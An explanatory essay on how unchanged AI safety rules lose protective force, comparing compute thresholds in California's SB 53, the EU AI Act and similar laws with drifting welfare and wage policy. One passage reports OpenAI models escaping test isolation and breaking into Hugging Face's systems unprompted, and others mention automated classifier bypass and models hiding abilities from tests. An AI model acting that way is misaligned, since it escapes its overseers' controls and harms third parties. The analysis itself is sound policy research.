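# Policy drift in AI safety: how unchanged rules lose protective force

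## The rules meant to keep frontier AI safe, and what changes around them

The federal minimum wage in the United States has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, but prices have risen. By 2022 the wage was worth 27.4% less, according to the estimate in Ursula Hackett's *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023). The loss has since grown to 30%, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Setting high standards for a federal minimum wage* (May 2026), or 34%, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *The Minimum Wage*. The law has no automatic adjustment for inflation, so only Congress can raise the wage, and it last voted to do so in 2007.

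Political scientists use the term "policy drift" for when a rule's effects change because circumstances changed and nobody updated the rule. This can happen in AI safety when a company or legislature writes a rule with certain AI systems in mind, and the systems and their uses later change. The unchanged rule then protects people less than it did.

The federal minimum wage also shows that a rule can lose force unevenly. Thirty states and the District of Columbia have set higher minimums, and the Economic Policy Institute notes that the federal minimum is now so low that almost nobody earns exactly $7.25. The roughly 55 million people who work in the other 20 states have no higher state minimum. A rule, including one on AI, can therefore lose most of its effect while something else still protects many of the people it covers.

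### Models and the companies that build them

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question or a file of computer code, into an output. Developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes.

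Running a model is separate from training it. The model's weights stay fixed while computer chips work out an answer to each request. A developer pays for most of the training before the model is finished, but the cost of running it recurs with every request, and thousands of copies can run at once. A regulator can therefore use a model's training compute to estimate how much effort went into building it, but not how many people use it or for what.

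A California Assembly committee's analysis describes frontier models as "the largest and most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems". A law needs a more precise definition, so that a company can check whether it applies. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of September 2025, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed to produce general outputs and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

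The two definitions cover the same systems on the day a legislature passes the law. They can cover different systems afterwards, because the "largest and most powerful" systems change every year while the number in the statute stays the same until someone amends it.

### Three kinds of rule

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and which safeguards it must add when a model has them. Safeguards are measures that make a dangerous capability harder to misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, scanning conversations for signs of misuse, limiting who gets access, and protecting the weights from theft. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, the research organization that proposed the idea in 2023, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the twelve policies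 set capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which more safeguards become mandatory, and all twelve commit the company to some safeguards on release.

OpenAI's experience with its model Astra in the summer of 2026 shows the parts working together. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two risk thresholds, High and Critical. The company may not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical must have safeguards in place even during development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

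According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened web browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and chained them together to run commands on the host computer. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

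The safeguards were already taking effect by then. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capabilities, was slowing Astra's development, and had paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. The company also trained Astra to refuse more. Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's set of cyber "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a limited group would get access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

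This looks like an old rule still working. OpenAI points out that it first published the framework in December 2023, "well before" models approached abilities at this level, and the framework still slowed the model down. However, OpenAI itself interprets "sufficiently minimized", so the threshold determines when the company must act but not how much protection it must provide. OpenAI also did not consider the text good enough to keep. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

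A usage policy is a company's set of rules on what customers may do with its models. A typical clause forbids them to use a model to write malicious software. Such a clause does little unless the company can detect breaches, so in practice its strength depends on the systems that enforce it. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse certain requests, uses automated classifiers (programs that scan requests and answers for misuse), and later investigates suspicious activity. It also has the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk.

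The remaining kind of rule is a law that applies above a threshold. SB 53 has two thresholds, one for compute and one for revenue. Every developer above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, and must publish basic information when it releases a new frontier model, including any general restrictions on use. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it must write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework. None of these requirements apply to a developer below the compute threshold, however capable its model is.

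These rules depend on each other. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and describe how they set their thresholds, but the developers choose the thresholds. The California Assembly analysis calls this "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. So if a company's framework comes to protect less, the statute does too, even when every regulated company complies fully.

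### Measuring what a rule does

Protective force is how much a rule reduces the risk it was written for. It has two components. Reach is the share of the dangerous activity that the rule covers, counting more dangerous activity more heavily. Effectiveness is the share of the covered risk that the rule's requirements actually remove. Protective force is reach multiplied by effectiveness. Here is an illustration with invented numbers, for a rule whose text stays the same throughout:

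Year 1: reach 0.90 × effectiveness 0.80 = protective force 0.72  
Year 3: reach 0.60 × effectiveness 0.50 = protective force 0.30

The rule removes 72% of the risk at the start and 30% at the end. Each component falls by less than two fifths, but their product falls by more than half, so two moderate losses that alarm nobody can combine into a large one. The components are multiplied because the covered risk then cancels out. If R is the total risk, C the part the rule covers, and D the part it removes, then C/R × D/C = D/R, the fraction of the total risk that the rule removes.

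Nobody can fill in these numbers for a real AI rule. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, attributes this to the lack of historical data and the possibility that the systems will fail in ways no one has seen before. Still, the formula helps distinguish a loss of reach, when a model falls outside a legal definition, from a loss of effectiveness, when a dangerous model can now pass a safety test. Widening the legal definition would not fix the second problem.

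The wage law has also lost effectiveness for reasons unrelated to inflation. The agency that enforces it has as many investigators as it had in 1948 but six times the caseload, according to 2016 work that Hackett cites, so the law can cover the same employers as before and still have less effect on what they do.

Protective force is also the proportion of risk that a rule removes, so it can stay the same while the world gets more dangerous. If the total risk doubles and a rule still removes 72% of it, the remaining harm doubles too, but it would be odd to say the rule had weakened.

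### What changes

Developers need less computing power every year to reach a given level of ability, a trend known as algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from better training data. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is that the requirement falls about tenfold a year. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and gives an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. Published estimates for the main phase of training run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Even at twofold a year, reaching the same ability would take an eighth of the compute after three years, whereas inflation took thirteen years to remove about a quarter of the wage floor's value.

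A law with a fixed compute threshold loses reach over time, because abilities that once required a model above the threshold become available below it. The law then misses smaller developers and cheaper models that have those abilities. The biggest developers stay above the threshold because they keep using more compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

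When a chatbot returns text, a person decides what to do with it. Models can now also work as agents, using tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities, but nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. It is hard to see how a usage policy could have prevented this, because such policies govern customers and no customer was involved.

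That incident took place inside the developer, before any release, and companies now use their own models heavily at this stage. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports how often the people who write the code for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, complete very demanding pieces of work. The share of working days with such a contribution rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This is indirect evidence because it measures output rather than AI use, but Epoch AI reads it as a sign that AI is helping. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a more dramatic report from November, which suggests that AI has greatly sped up Anthropic's development of new AI.

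Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. A rule that takes effect only on release does not cover this use, however good its requirements are. Some rules do apply before release. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with protections for each.

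The number of users also matters, though the evidence for its growth is rougher. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This is a poor measure of the number of users because some of that capacity goes into training, but much of it is for running models for users. More use means more attempts at misuse. Suppose a model refuses 91.5% of jailbreak attempts, as Astra did in OpenAI's tests, and the number of attempts increases tenfold. The refusal rate is unchanged, but ten times as many attempts get past the model, leaving the other safeguards to stop them. Where people have to review suspicious cases, a fixed staff will fall behind, as the wage investigators did, and the review will become less effective too.

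Attackers are improving partly because they can use AI themselves. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and hundreds of people have taken part. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method that could get past its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all of those participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as complete on October 6, after a comparison of an automated attack system with the outsiders' results on the biological classifiers. Anthropic built the system to find weaknesses before others do, but an attacker with a capable enough model could presumably build something similar. A classifier that was adequate against human testers working by hand would then stop fewer attacks, even though the rule requiring it had not changed.

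## Policy drift and how it differs from conversion, layering and revision

The term "policy drift" comes from research on the American welfare state. In 1994 the political scientist Paul Pierson concluded that conservatives in Britain and the United States had tried hard to shrink social programs and had mostly failed, because the programs were popular and the people who relied on them fought cuts. Research over the next decade largely supported his conclusion. Jacob Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, accepted that most American programs had kept their rules, but asked how much of the risk people faced was still covered by those rules.

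Hacker argued that the programs covered less and less of the risk families faced. They dated from a time when most of a family's risks came from the father's job. From the 1970s onward, the pay of less skilled men fell, part-time and temporary work spread, and more marriages ended in divorce. Families could now lose their income in more ways, but the programs still insured them against much the same risks as before. Hacker conceded that there was little good data on what had happened to benefit rules or how they affected people, so it was clearer how protection had declined than by how much.

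Hacker defined drift as "changes in the operation or effect of policies" that happen "without significant changes in those policies' structure". Earlier researchers had missed it because they looked for decisions, such as changes to the law. In the early 1990s, for instance, opponents defeated a plan to extend health coverage while fewer and fewer people were getting it through their jobs. A count of legal changes would omit this defeat, but Hacker considers it hugely important because it allowed private coverage to keep shrinking.

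### An exemption that kept growing

Hacker's worked example is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), a federal law mainly about pensions. A minor clause that almost nobody noticed at the time exempted self-insured health plans from state regulation. In a self-insured plan, the employer pays its workers' medical bills directly instead of buying a policy from an insurer.

Before 1974 the states alone regulated private health insurance, and most plans belonged to insurers that covered many workplaces, so firms with healthy workers helped pay for firms with sick ones. The exemption let a firm with healthy workers escape state rules and stop sharing costs by insuring itself. Corporations rushed to do so, and Galvin and Hacker (2020) report in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* that most large employers eventually insured themselves. The wording of the clause stayed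 the same while more and more people ended up in plans that the states could not regulate.

This mattered more over time because the states had become the main place where reformers tried to extend health coverage. Employers only had to keep Congress from amending the existing law. They managed that fairly easily because they had lobbying power, the issue was complicated, and the American system makes changing a rule much harder than leaving it alone.

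Prices would have risen whatever the minimum wage law said, but the ERISA exemption itself caused much of the change in circumstances by rewarding employers for moving into it. Each employer that moved then had a reason to defend the exemption, so opposition to amending it grew along with the problem. An AI law that exempts models below some size could start the same process if developers design models to fit under the limit.

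### Four ways a rule can change

Hacker places drift alongside three other kinds of change and sorts them by the options open to someone who dislikes a rule's results. One option is to keep the rule but interpret or administer it differently. This is easy if the rule has vague aims, gives its administrators a lot of discretion and has no organized supporters to object. A public pension is hard to change this way because a formula fixes nearly every payment and retirees defend the program. A tax break for workplace benefits is easy to change this way because employers decide whether to offer benefits, which ones to offer, and to whom.

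The other option is to replace the rule formally. How hard this is depends mostly on how many separate bodies in the political system have to agree and how far apart their views are. Hacker's figure combines the difficulty of each option and gives an example from American social policy in each cell.

| | Hard to bend from within | Easy to bend from within |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to replace formally | Drift: public programs and private benefits protect people against fewer of their risks | Conversion: employers restructure the workplace benefits that tax breaks subsidize |
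| Easy to replace formally | Layering: Congress creates and expands tax subsidies for private retirement accounts | Revision: Congress passes the 1996 welfare reform |

In the drift cell neither option works, so the rule stays as it is and circumstances change its effects.

Conversion means using an existing rule for a new purpose without rewriting it. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the example of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. Congress aimed it at business trusts "in restraint of trade", but corporations persuaded federal courts that union organizing restrained trade too.

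Layering adds a new rule beside or on top of an old one, which changes how the old one works. For example, subsidies for private retirement accounts left the public pension in place but gave it a competitor. Revision is an open, formal change to a rule's text. The 1996 US welfare reform, for example, overhauled cash assistance for poor families, who were too weakly organized to defend it.

The figure implies that AI statutes with precise thresholds will drift. Officials cannot reinterpret the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53, and changing it takes an amendment. The figure also implies that vague powers will be open to conversion. An agency with a duty to prevent "unreasonable risk" from AI could address new dangers without a new law, or could use the power for something that has little to do with safety. Companies can rewrite their own frameworks whenever they like, so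 the figure implies that they will revise them, as OpenAI was already doing in August 2026.

These predictions are only about which kind of change is most likely, and they depend on the legislature. A legislature that passes AI laws easily but does not want to reopen an old law with strong defenders will layer new rules on top of it.

Company frameworks fit the figure least well. Hacker had in mind opponents of a program who lacked the votes to repeal it, whereas a company writes and interprets its own framework and is the only party that has to follow it. Political gridlock cannot stop a company from updating its framework, so if it leaves an outdated one alone for years, either it finds the old text convenient or it has not got around to changing it.

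### Whether someone has to hold the rule in place

Hacker's 2004 article allowed for both unintended drift and drift that somebody engineered by blocking updates. In 2015, Hacker and colleagues defined drift more narrowly, as occurring when rules are "deliberately held in place" while their context shifts. By this definition, a rule that has gone out of date because everyone forgot about it has not drifted. People who want drift need only prevent updates. They are most likely to succeed if the rule's effects depend heavily on circumstances, if nothing in its design keeps it up to date, and if amendments are easy to block.

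Galvin and Hacker then loosened the definition again, writing, "Drift does not require active blocking." Lawmakers may simply lack the votes for an update or be busy with other things. Galvin and Hacker still consider deliberate blocking more interesting for theory, so the disagreement is partly about what political scientists want to explain.

*Evolutionary approaches to the concept of drift in policy studies* traces how the definition of drift became stricter and proposes separating changes in a rule's effects more clearly from people's responses to them. Circumstances change the effects first. People may not notice, but if they do, they may reverse the change or adapt to it. On this view, drift can happen even if nobody blocked a reform. Yet the paper's own test for drift requires evidence that some interest used its power to stop a reform, which makes intent a requirement again.

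The paper's case study shows the problem with that test. Since the National Insurance Act of 1911, British doctors have prescribed medicines and pharmacists have dispensed them, partly because the government feared that doctors who sold medicines would prescribe too many. Computers can now monitor what doctors prescribe and robots can do much of the dispensing, which would free pharmacists to advise patients. The paper dates the drift only from 2000, when the government took up pharmacy reform and pharmacy owners stood to lose money from it. It classes the decades before that as mere inaction, although pharmacists had been complaining about the arrangement since the mid-1980s. Patients in the 1990s still missed out, even if nobody could be blamed for it.

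For safety rules, the definition of drift that doesn't require intent is more useful. If an outdated rule fails to stop a dangerous model, the victims suffer the same harm whether a lobbyist blocked the update or a committee forgot about it. But intent matters when choosing a remedy. A duty to review the rule every two years would help a forgetful committee, but a group strong enough to block an amendment can probably also block whatever the review recommends.

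Intent is also hard to prove. In *Litigating Policy Drift*, Ursula Hackett points out that nobody can observe lawmakers' intentions directly, and that they may have failed to act only because they were busy. Hackett is more willing to infer a strategy when lawmakers vote down an update or could have predicted the change, as with inflation. The falling cost of training an AI model of a given ability is also predictable. Researchers publish estimates of the decline, so a legislature that sets a compute threshold today would find it hard to claim later that the decline surprised it.

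### Who organizes in response

Galvin and Hacker attribute four features to drift. The rule stays in force and keeps its authority, its effects change, the new effects create new problems, and the process tends to be slow and hard to notice. They use these features to predict how people will react. Because the rule still binds, the people it fails have to work around it. Organizations built around the old effects weaken and must adapt or disappear, while new organizations emerge in response to the new problems. Because the process is slow, the response comes late, often after the people who benefit from the drift have become powerful.

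American labor law is their clearest case. The Wagner Act of 1935 governs relations between unions and private employers, and Congress last amended it in 1959. The share of workers in unions peaked at about a third in the 1940s, but by 2018 only 6.4% of private-sector workers belonged to one. The Act bars states from making their own rules for the workers it covers, so campaigners turned to a different body of law and persuaded states to set minimum standards for individual workers. Unions tried new tactics, and new groups formed to represent people whom the Act leaves out, such as domestic workers and independent contractors.

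The workarounds created new problems. The new groups compete with the unions for money, and some union contracts send grievances to private arbitration, which can deprive workers of their rights under the newer state laws.

In health care, drift eventually began to hurt the groups that had benefited from it. Between 2000 and 2007, the share of workers with insurance from their employer fell by almost ten percentage points. Insurers lost business, hospitals treated more patients who could not pay, and both became more willing to accept the reform that Congress passed in 2010. In the labor case, employers kept benefiting from weak unions and so had no reason to accept reform.

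Drift can also expand a program. Federal disability insurance supported 0.18% of the workforce in 1957 and 4.7% in 2016, largely because more women took jobs, the workforce aged and less educated men found it harder to get work. Some of the growth came from revision and conversion, as Galvin and Hacker acknowledge, because a 1984 law told officials to develop new standards for judging disability and they used it to accept more claims. An AI rule could expand similarly if an unchanged threshold came to cover many harmless systems.

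Galvin and Hacker chose only cases of drift because they wanted to study its consequences. Without comparison cases where policies did not drift, they cannot show how much of the organizing would have happened anyway, and they claim only that drift shaped the form the organizing took.

The response to drift could also be weaker in AI. Drift in labor and health care policy took decades, which gave people time to organize, whereas a compute threshold could be badly out of date in three years. Uninsured workers also knew they were uninsured, but the people whom a weakened AI safety rule fails to protect may not know it until something goes wrong, so researchers and campaigners have to organize on their behalf.

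### Frozen numbers and frozen categories

A rule has to be rigid to drift, and Hackett distinguishes two kinds of rigidity. One is interval freezing, in which a rule contains a fixed number that nobody adjusts as conditions change. In 1934 Congress put a $200 tax on machine guns, short-barreled shotguns and certain other weapons. That was worth more than $4,000 in today's money, enough to keep most people from owning these weapons. By 2023 inflation had cut the tax to 5% of its original value and it no longer served its purpose, although other restrictions on the weapons remained.

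A rule can also become stricter when a number in it stays fixed. Between 1976 and 2002, individuals could give a candidate for federal office no more than $1,000. Inflation cut the value of the limit by more than two-thirds while campaigns became more expensive, until Congress tied the limit to inflation.

Categorical freezing occurs when a rule's definition of who or what it covers stays fixed while the people or things themselves change. American states could once collect sales tax only from companies with a physical presence in the state. When shopping moved online, out-of-state sellers gained an advantage over local shops and the states lost a lot of revenue. Unemployment insurance has a similar problem because it covers employees but not independent contractors, who make up as much as 15% of all workers in recent surveys. As more people work for ride-share companies and similar businesses,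 the safety net covers less of the workforce, even though nobody has cut it.

AI rules contain both frozen numbers, such as SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and terms that can become frozen categories, such as "foundation model", "release" and "user". Frozen numbers are easier to deal with. With a price index, anyone can calculate how inflation has changed the real value of a $200 tax, and a formula can correct for it automatically. But whether an AI agent that opens its own account with another AI service counts as a "user" is a question that somebody has to notice and then decide.

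Hackett finds several reasons why American courts seldom update rules that legislators have left unchanged. Judges do not want to look as if they are writing legislation, and a precise number leaves them less room for interpretation than a vague standard would. People often cannot tell which old rule is hurting them. Even if they can, a court will hear their case only if they show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would remedy, which is difficult when the harm has built up over decades.

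Judges also value clarity in a rule. In *Quill v. North Dakota* (1992), the Supreme Court kept the physical-presence rule for sales tax partly because firm boundaries prevent lawsuits and let businesses plan. Lawmakers can plausibly deny responsibility for drift because they did not cause the inflation or invent online shopping, so a judge looking for unlawful intent will find little evidence of it.

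The Court abandoned the physical-presence rule in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), after 26 years, but it could do so without rewriting a statute because the rule came from its own reading of the Constitution. The states with a sales tax then adopted new fixed thresholds, typically taxing any outside seller with $100,000 in sales or more than 200 transactions in the state. As online trade grew, the transaction threshold began to cover very small businesses, and South Dakota repealed its own in 2023.

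Hackett argues from selected disputes and does not measure how often such lawsuits succeed. The reasoning also applies to AI, where the need to show an injury looks like an especially serious obstacle. If a weakened rule has made a catastrophe more likely but the catastrophe has not happened, nobody has much of an injury to show a court.

### How to show that a rule has drifted

It is easy to call an old rule outdated and much harder to show that it has drifted. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, complained that researchers wrote about drift, conversion and layering without clear observable signs for telling them apart, and proposed some. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2016), in *Reassessing Policy Drift*, warned that inaction is hard to see, which sets a high bar for evidence. Together with the definitions above, their work suggests that a claim of drift has to establish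 four things:

1. a baseline purpose, meaning what the rule was supposed to achieve when its authors adopted it
2. a change in the circumstances around the rule
3. a change in the rule's effect that results from those circumstances
4. an available update that nobody made

The change in effect is usually the hardest to establish because other things are changing too. Waddan and colleagues recommend comparing outcomes. With the minimum wage, for example, a researcher can compare states that rely on the federal minimum with states that raise their own, since prices rise in both.

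They also want researchers to state the period they are studying, because a rule can look badly eroded from one starting date and healthy from another. Researchers should also check how any reforms meant to relieve the drift worked in practice. A later law may have restored the protection even though the original text is unchanged, or it may have achieved nothing because nobody carried it out.

Some real losses of protection do not count as drift because no update to the rule is available. Suppose a rule requires companies to test models for a dangerous ability, and newer models can hide that ability from every test anyone knows how to build. The rule then protects less than it did, but legislators have no better test to write into it. The remedy is research, and it would be a mistake to blame the legislature for drift.

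The most serious objection concerns the baseline purpose. Hackett writes that "there is no neutral standard of policy modification", and people disagree about whether an unchanged rule is outdated or stable. American liberals complain when inflation erodes a benefit that Congress has not raised, while conservatives complain that affirmative action quotas and special election rules for particular places have outlived their reasons. Each side picks the purpose that makes its own complaint look like a loss. Hacker also cautioned against assuming that the welfare state should naturally adjust to new risks.

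The objection applies fully to AI thresholds. A legislature may set a compute threshold both to catch dangerous models and to spare small companies the paperwork. Once small companies can train dangerous models below the threshold, the law misses those models but still spares the companies the paperwork. Someone who cares mostly about small companies could fairly claim that the law is working as intended.

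A partial answer is to take a law's purposes from what its drafters wrote at the time and report the change in effect separately for each purpose. Critics can then check a claim such as "the law now catches half as many of the dangerous models as it did". They may still disagree about whether the legislature should respond, which measurement can't settle.

Two invented cases show how the criteria work. In the first, a legislature requires safety tests for every AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The law's purpose, stated in its preamble, is that no model able to help design a dangerous virus should go on sale untested. In the first year, four models on the market have this ability, and the law covers all four. Three years later, better training methods allow smaller developers to build models with the same ability. Fifteen models now have it, and the law covers six. A bill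 to require tests for any model with the ability, whatever its size, has died in committee.

This is drift because the law's purpose is on record, changes in training methods have cut its coverage from 100% to 40%, and legislators had a proposed update before them. A careful researcher would still check whether the nine models outside the law are tested anyway. If the developers of seven of them run the same tests because their insurers require it, then 13 of the 15 models are tested, and the public has lost much less protection than the fall in coverage suggests.

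In the other case, a company's usage policy promises that its staff will review every flagged conversation within a day, but two years later they review only half of them in time. If the number of flagged conversations has doubled while the team has stayed the same size, and the company could have hired more reviewers, the policy has drifted in the same way as the enforcement of the wage law. If the company has halved the team while the number of flagged conversations has stayed the same, no outside circumstance has changed, and the company has stopped keeping its promise. The policy's text and the backlog look the same either way, so an outsider would need the staffing records to know which had happened.

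## Training-compute thresholds: how a fixed number covers too little or too much

Like the invented law that required tests above 10^25 operations, the European Union's AI Act and the real frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois use a fixed amount of training compute to decide which models face extra rules. Such a threshold is a case of interval freezing. Better training methods can give models below it dangerous abilities, while bigger budgets can take more and more ordinary models above it.

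### The numbers and what they trigger

Compute thresholds are usually stated in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a decimal point.

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm to society. A model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, which still contains that threshold.

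California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same number. As in California, "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, have further duties.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue | What developers above the thresholds must do |
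|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | No test | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million for the further duties | All: report critical incidents within 15 days and publish basic facts about new models. Large developers: publish and follow a safety framework, send the state summaries of internal-use risks |
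| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Similar to California, but with 72 hours to report incidents. Large developers also file a disclosure statement |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Similar to New York. Large developers also need a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the states' threshold matches the one in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about their training plans, weight security and safety test results. It also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the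 order in January 2025. The states have no separate threshold for biological models.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Ideally, a legislature would regulate models by how dangerous they are, but nobody can measure that before a model exists. Developers can, however, estimate training compute before training starts, using the model's design and the amount of training data (Heim and Koessler 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The EU Act makes use of this. According to its recital 112 (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman), developers have to plan training and reserve computing power in advance, so they can often tell the authorities early that a model will cross the threshold.

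Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer can train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, but cutting the training compute generally makes the whole model worse. A cloud provider could check the total from its own records without seeing how the model works. Governments have not set up such checks, however. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that they rely on the figures developers report.

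Another attraction of a high threshold is that it spares small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price. Supporters of SB 53, quoted in a California Legislature bill analysis, argued that the bill would apply only to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

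Compute is only indirectly related to danger. Training a model with more compute reduces its prediction errors, which usually makes it more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these links is imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

### How abilities slip below the threshold

Algorithmic progress weakens the connection further. Suppose an ability first requires C operations of training compute, and better methods cut the requirement by a factor of g every year. After t years, the ability requires

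C / g^t

operations. It falls below a threshold T after log(C/T) / log(g) years.

If the first model with some dangerous ability needed 10^26 FLOP to train, later developers could reach the same ability with less compute. The table shows how quickly the compute needed would fall at three rates of progress.

| Yearly improvement, g | Compute needed after three years | Time until it needs less than 10^25 FLOP |
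|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Under the state laws, this ability starts right at the threshold, so any progress takes it below. The EU's lower threshold gives regulators another seven months to two years. The delay depends only on the rate of progress and the ratio between C and T, so an ability that first requires 10^27 operations would stay above the states' threshold for the same length of time.

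The formula shows when a smaller model with the ability becomes possible using the best known methods. A small developer may take longer, because leading companies keep some of their methods secret.

In July 2026, almost three years after the executive order, Illinois adopted the same number. Even if g is only 3, the compute needed for a given ability had fallen about 19-fold by then. A model right at the Illinois threshold could therefore have abilities that would have required about 2 × 10^27 operations in October 2023, so the law exempts much more capable models than the order did when it was issued.

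### Why estimates of progress differ so much

The rates of 3 and 60 are the low and high ends of the range of estimates that *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites. Anson Ho's best guess is 10.

Part of the difference probably comes from what researchers measure. To estimate g, they must decide when two models are equally good, and Heim and Koessler find no agreement on how to do this. Researchers can compare how well the models predict unseen text, which improves smoothly with compute but reveals little about what a model can do in practice. They can also compare scores on tests of particular skills. These scores are more relevant to risk but can jump suddenly.

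Researchers also have to decide when to test a model, because developers keep improving it after the main phase of training, through further training on selected examples and better ways of prompting it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Yet in 2024 the extra training usually took about 1% of the main phase's compute.

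Suppose the main phase becomes three times as efficient in a year, and new methods for the later stages bring a further fivefold gain. Testing models right after the main phase will give a g of 3, while testing the finished models will give 15. Both figures are correct, but the second matters more for safety because people use the finished models.

The highest estimates are hard to believe as long-run rates. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. If g were 60 for three years, a single A100 could take about two and a half weeks to train a model that once needed 10^26 operations. The figure of 60 more plausibly describes a burst of progress or a particular kind of task.

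### Why ordinary models cross the threshold

The same number also becomes too low as the biggest models use more compute. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler put the training compute of frontier models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold was at the bottom of this range and the American threshold was at the top, so the American one applied mainly to models that did not exist yet.

Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, two years would move the whole range up 25-fold, to between 2.5 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^27 operations, above both the EU and state thresholds. Heim and Koessler called regulating models below the frontier "a very cautious approach". The EU and the states appear to have moved towards it without anyone deciding to.

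Counts of models suggest the same thing. As of July 2024, developers had officially reported only one model available in the EU above 10^25 FLOP, Inflection-2, and outside estimates added a few more, including GPT-4. An undated count by Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models above that level. The count is uncertain because many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch AI has to estimate it, sometimes from a model's test scores. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would cross the threshold in the coming months, so the number has probably risen since. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

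Fewer models exceed the American threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number at "only a few" in October 2025, and it should grow for the same reason.

A company that trains a model as large as GPT-4 today must either accept the EU's duties for systemic risk or argue that they should not apply, even if dozens of better models are available. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold is meant to capture "the most advanced models", so covering a model that dozens of others surpass departs from the law's purpose.

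If a rule covers more models but the regulator's staff does not grow, the regulator will have less time for each model, just as the wage investigators had less time for each case. The rule may then become less effective, although covering extra models does not by itself make the public less safe.

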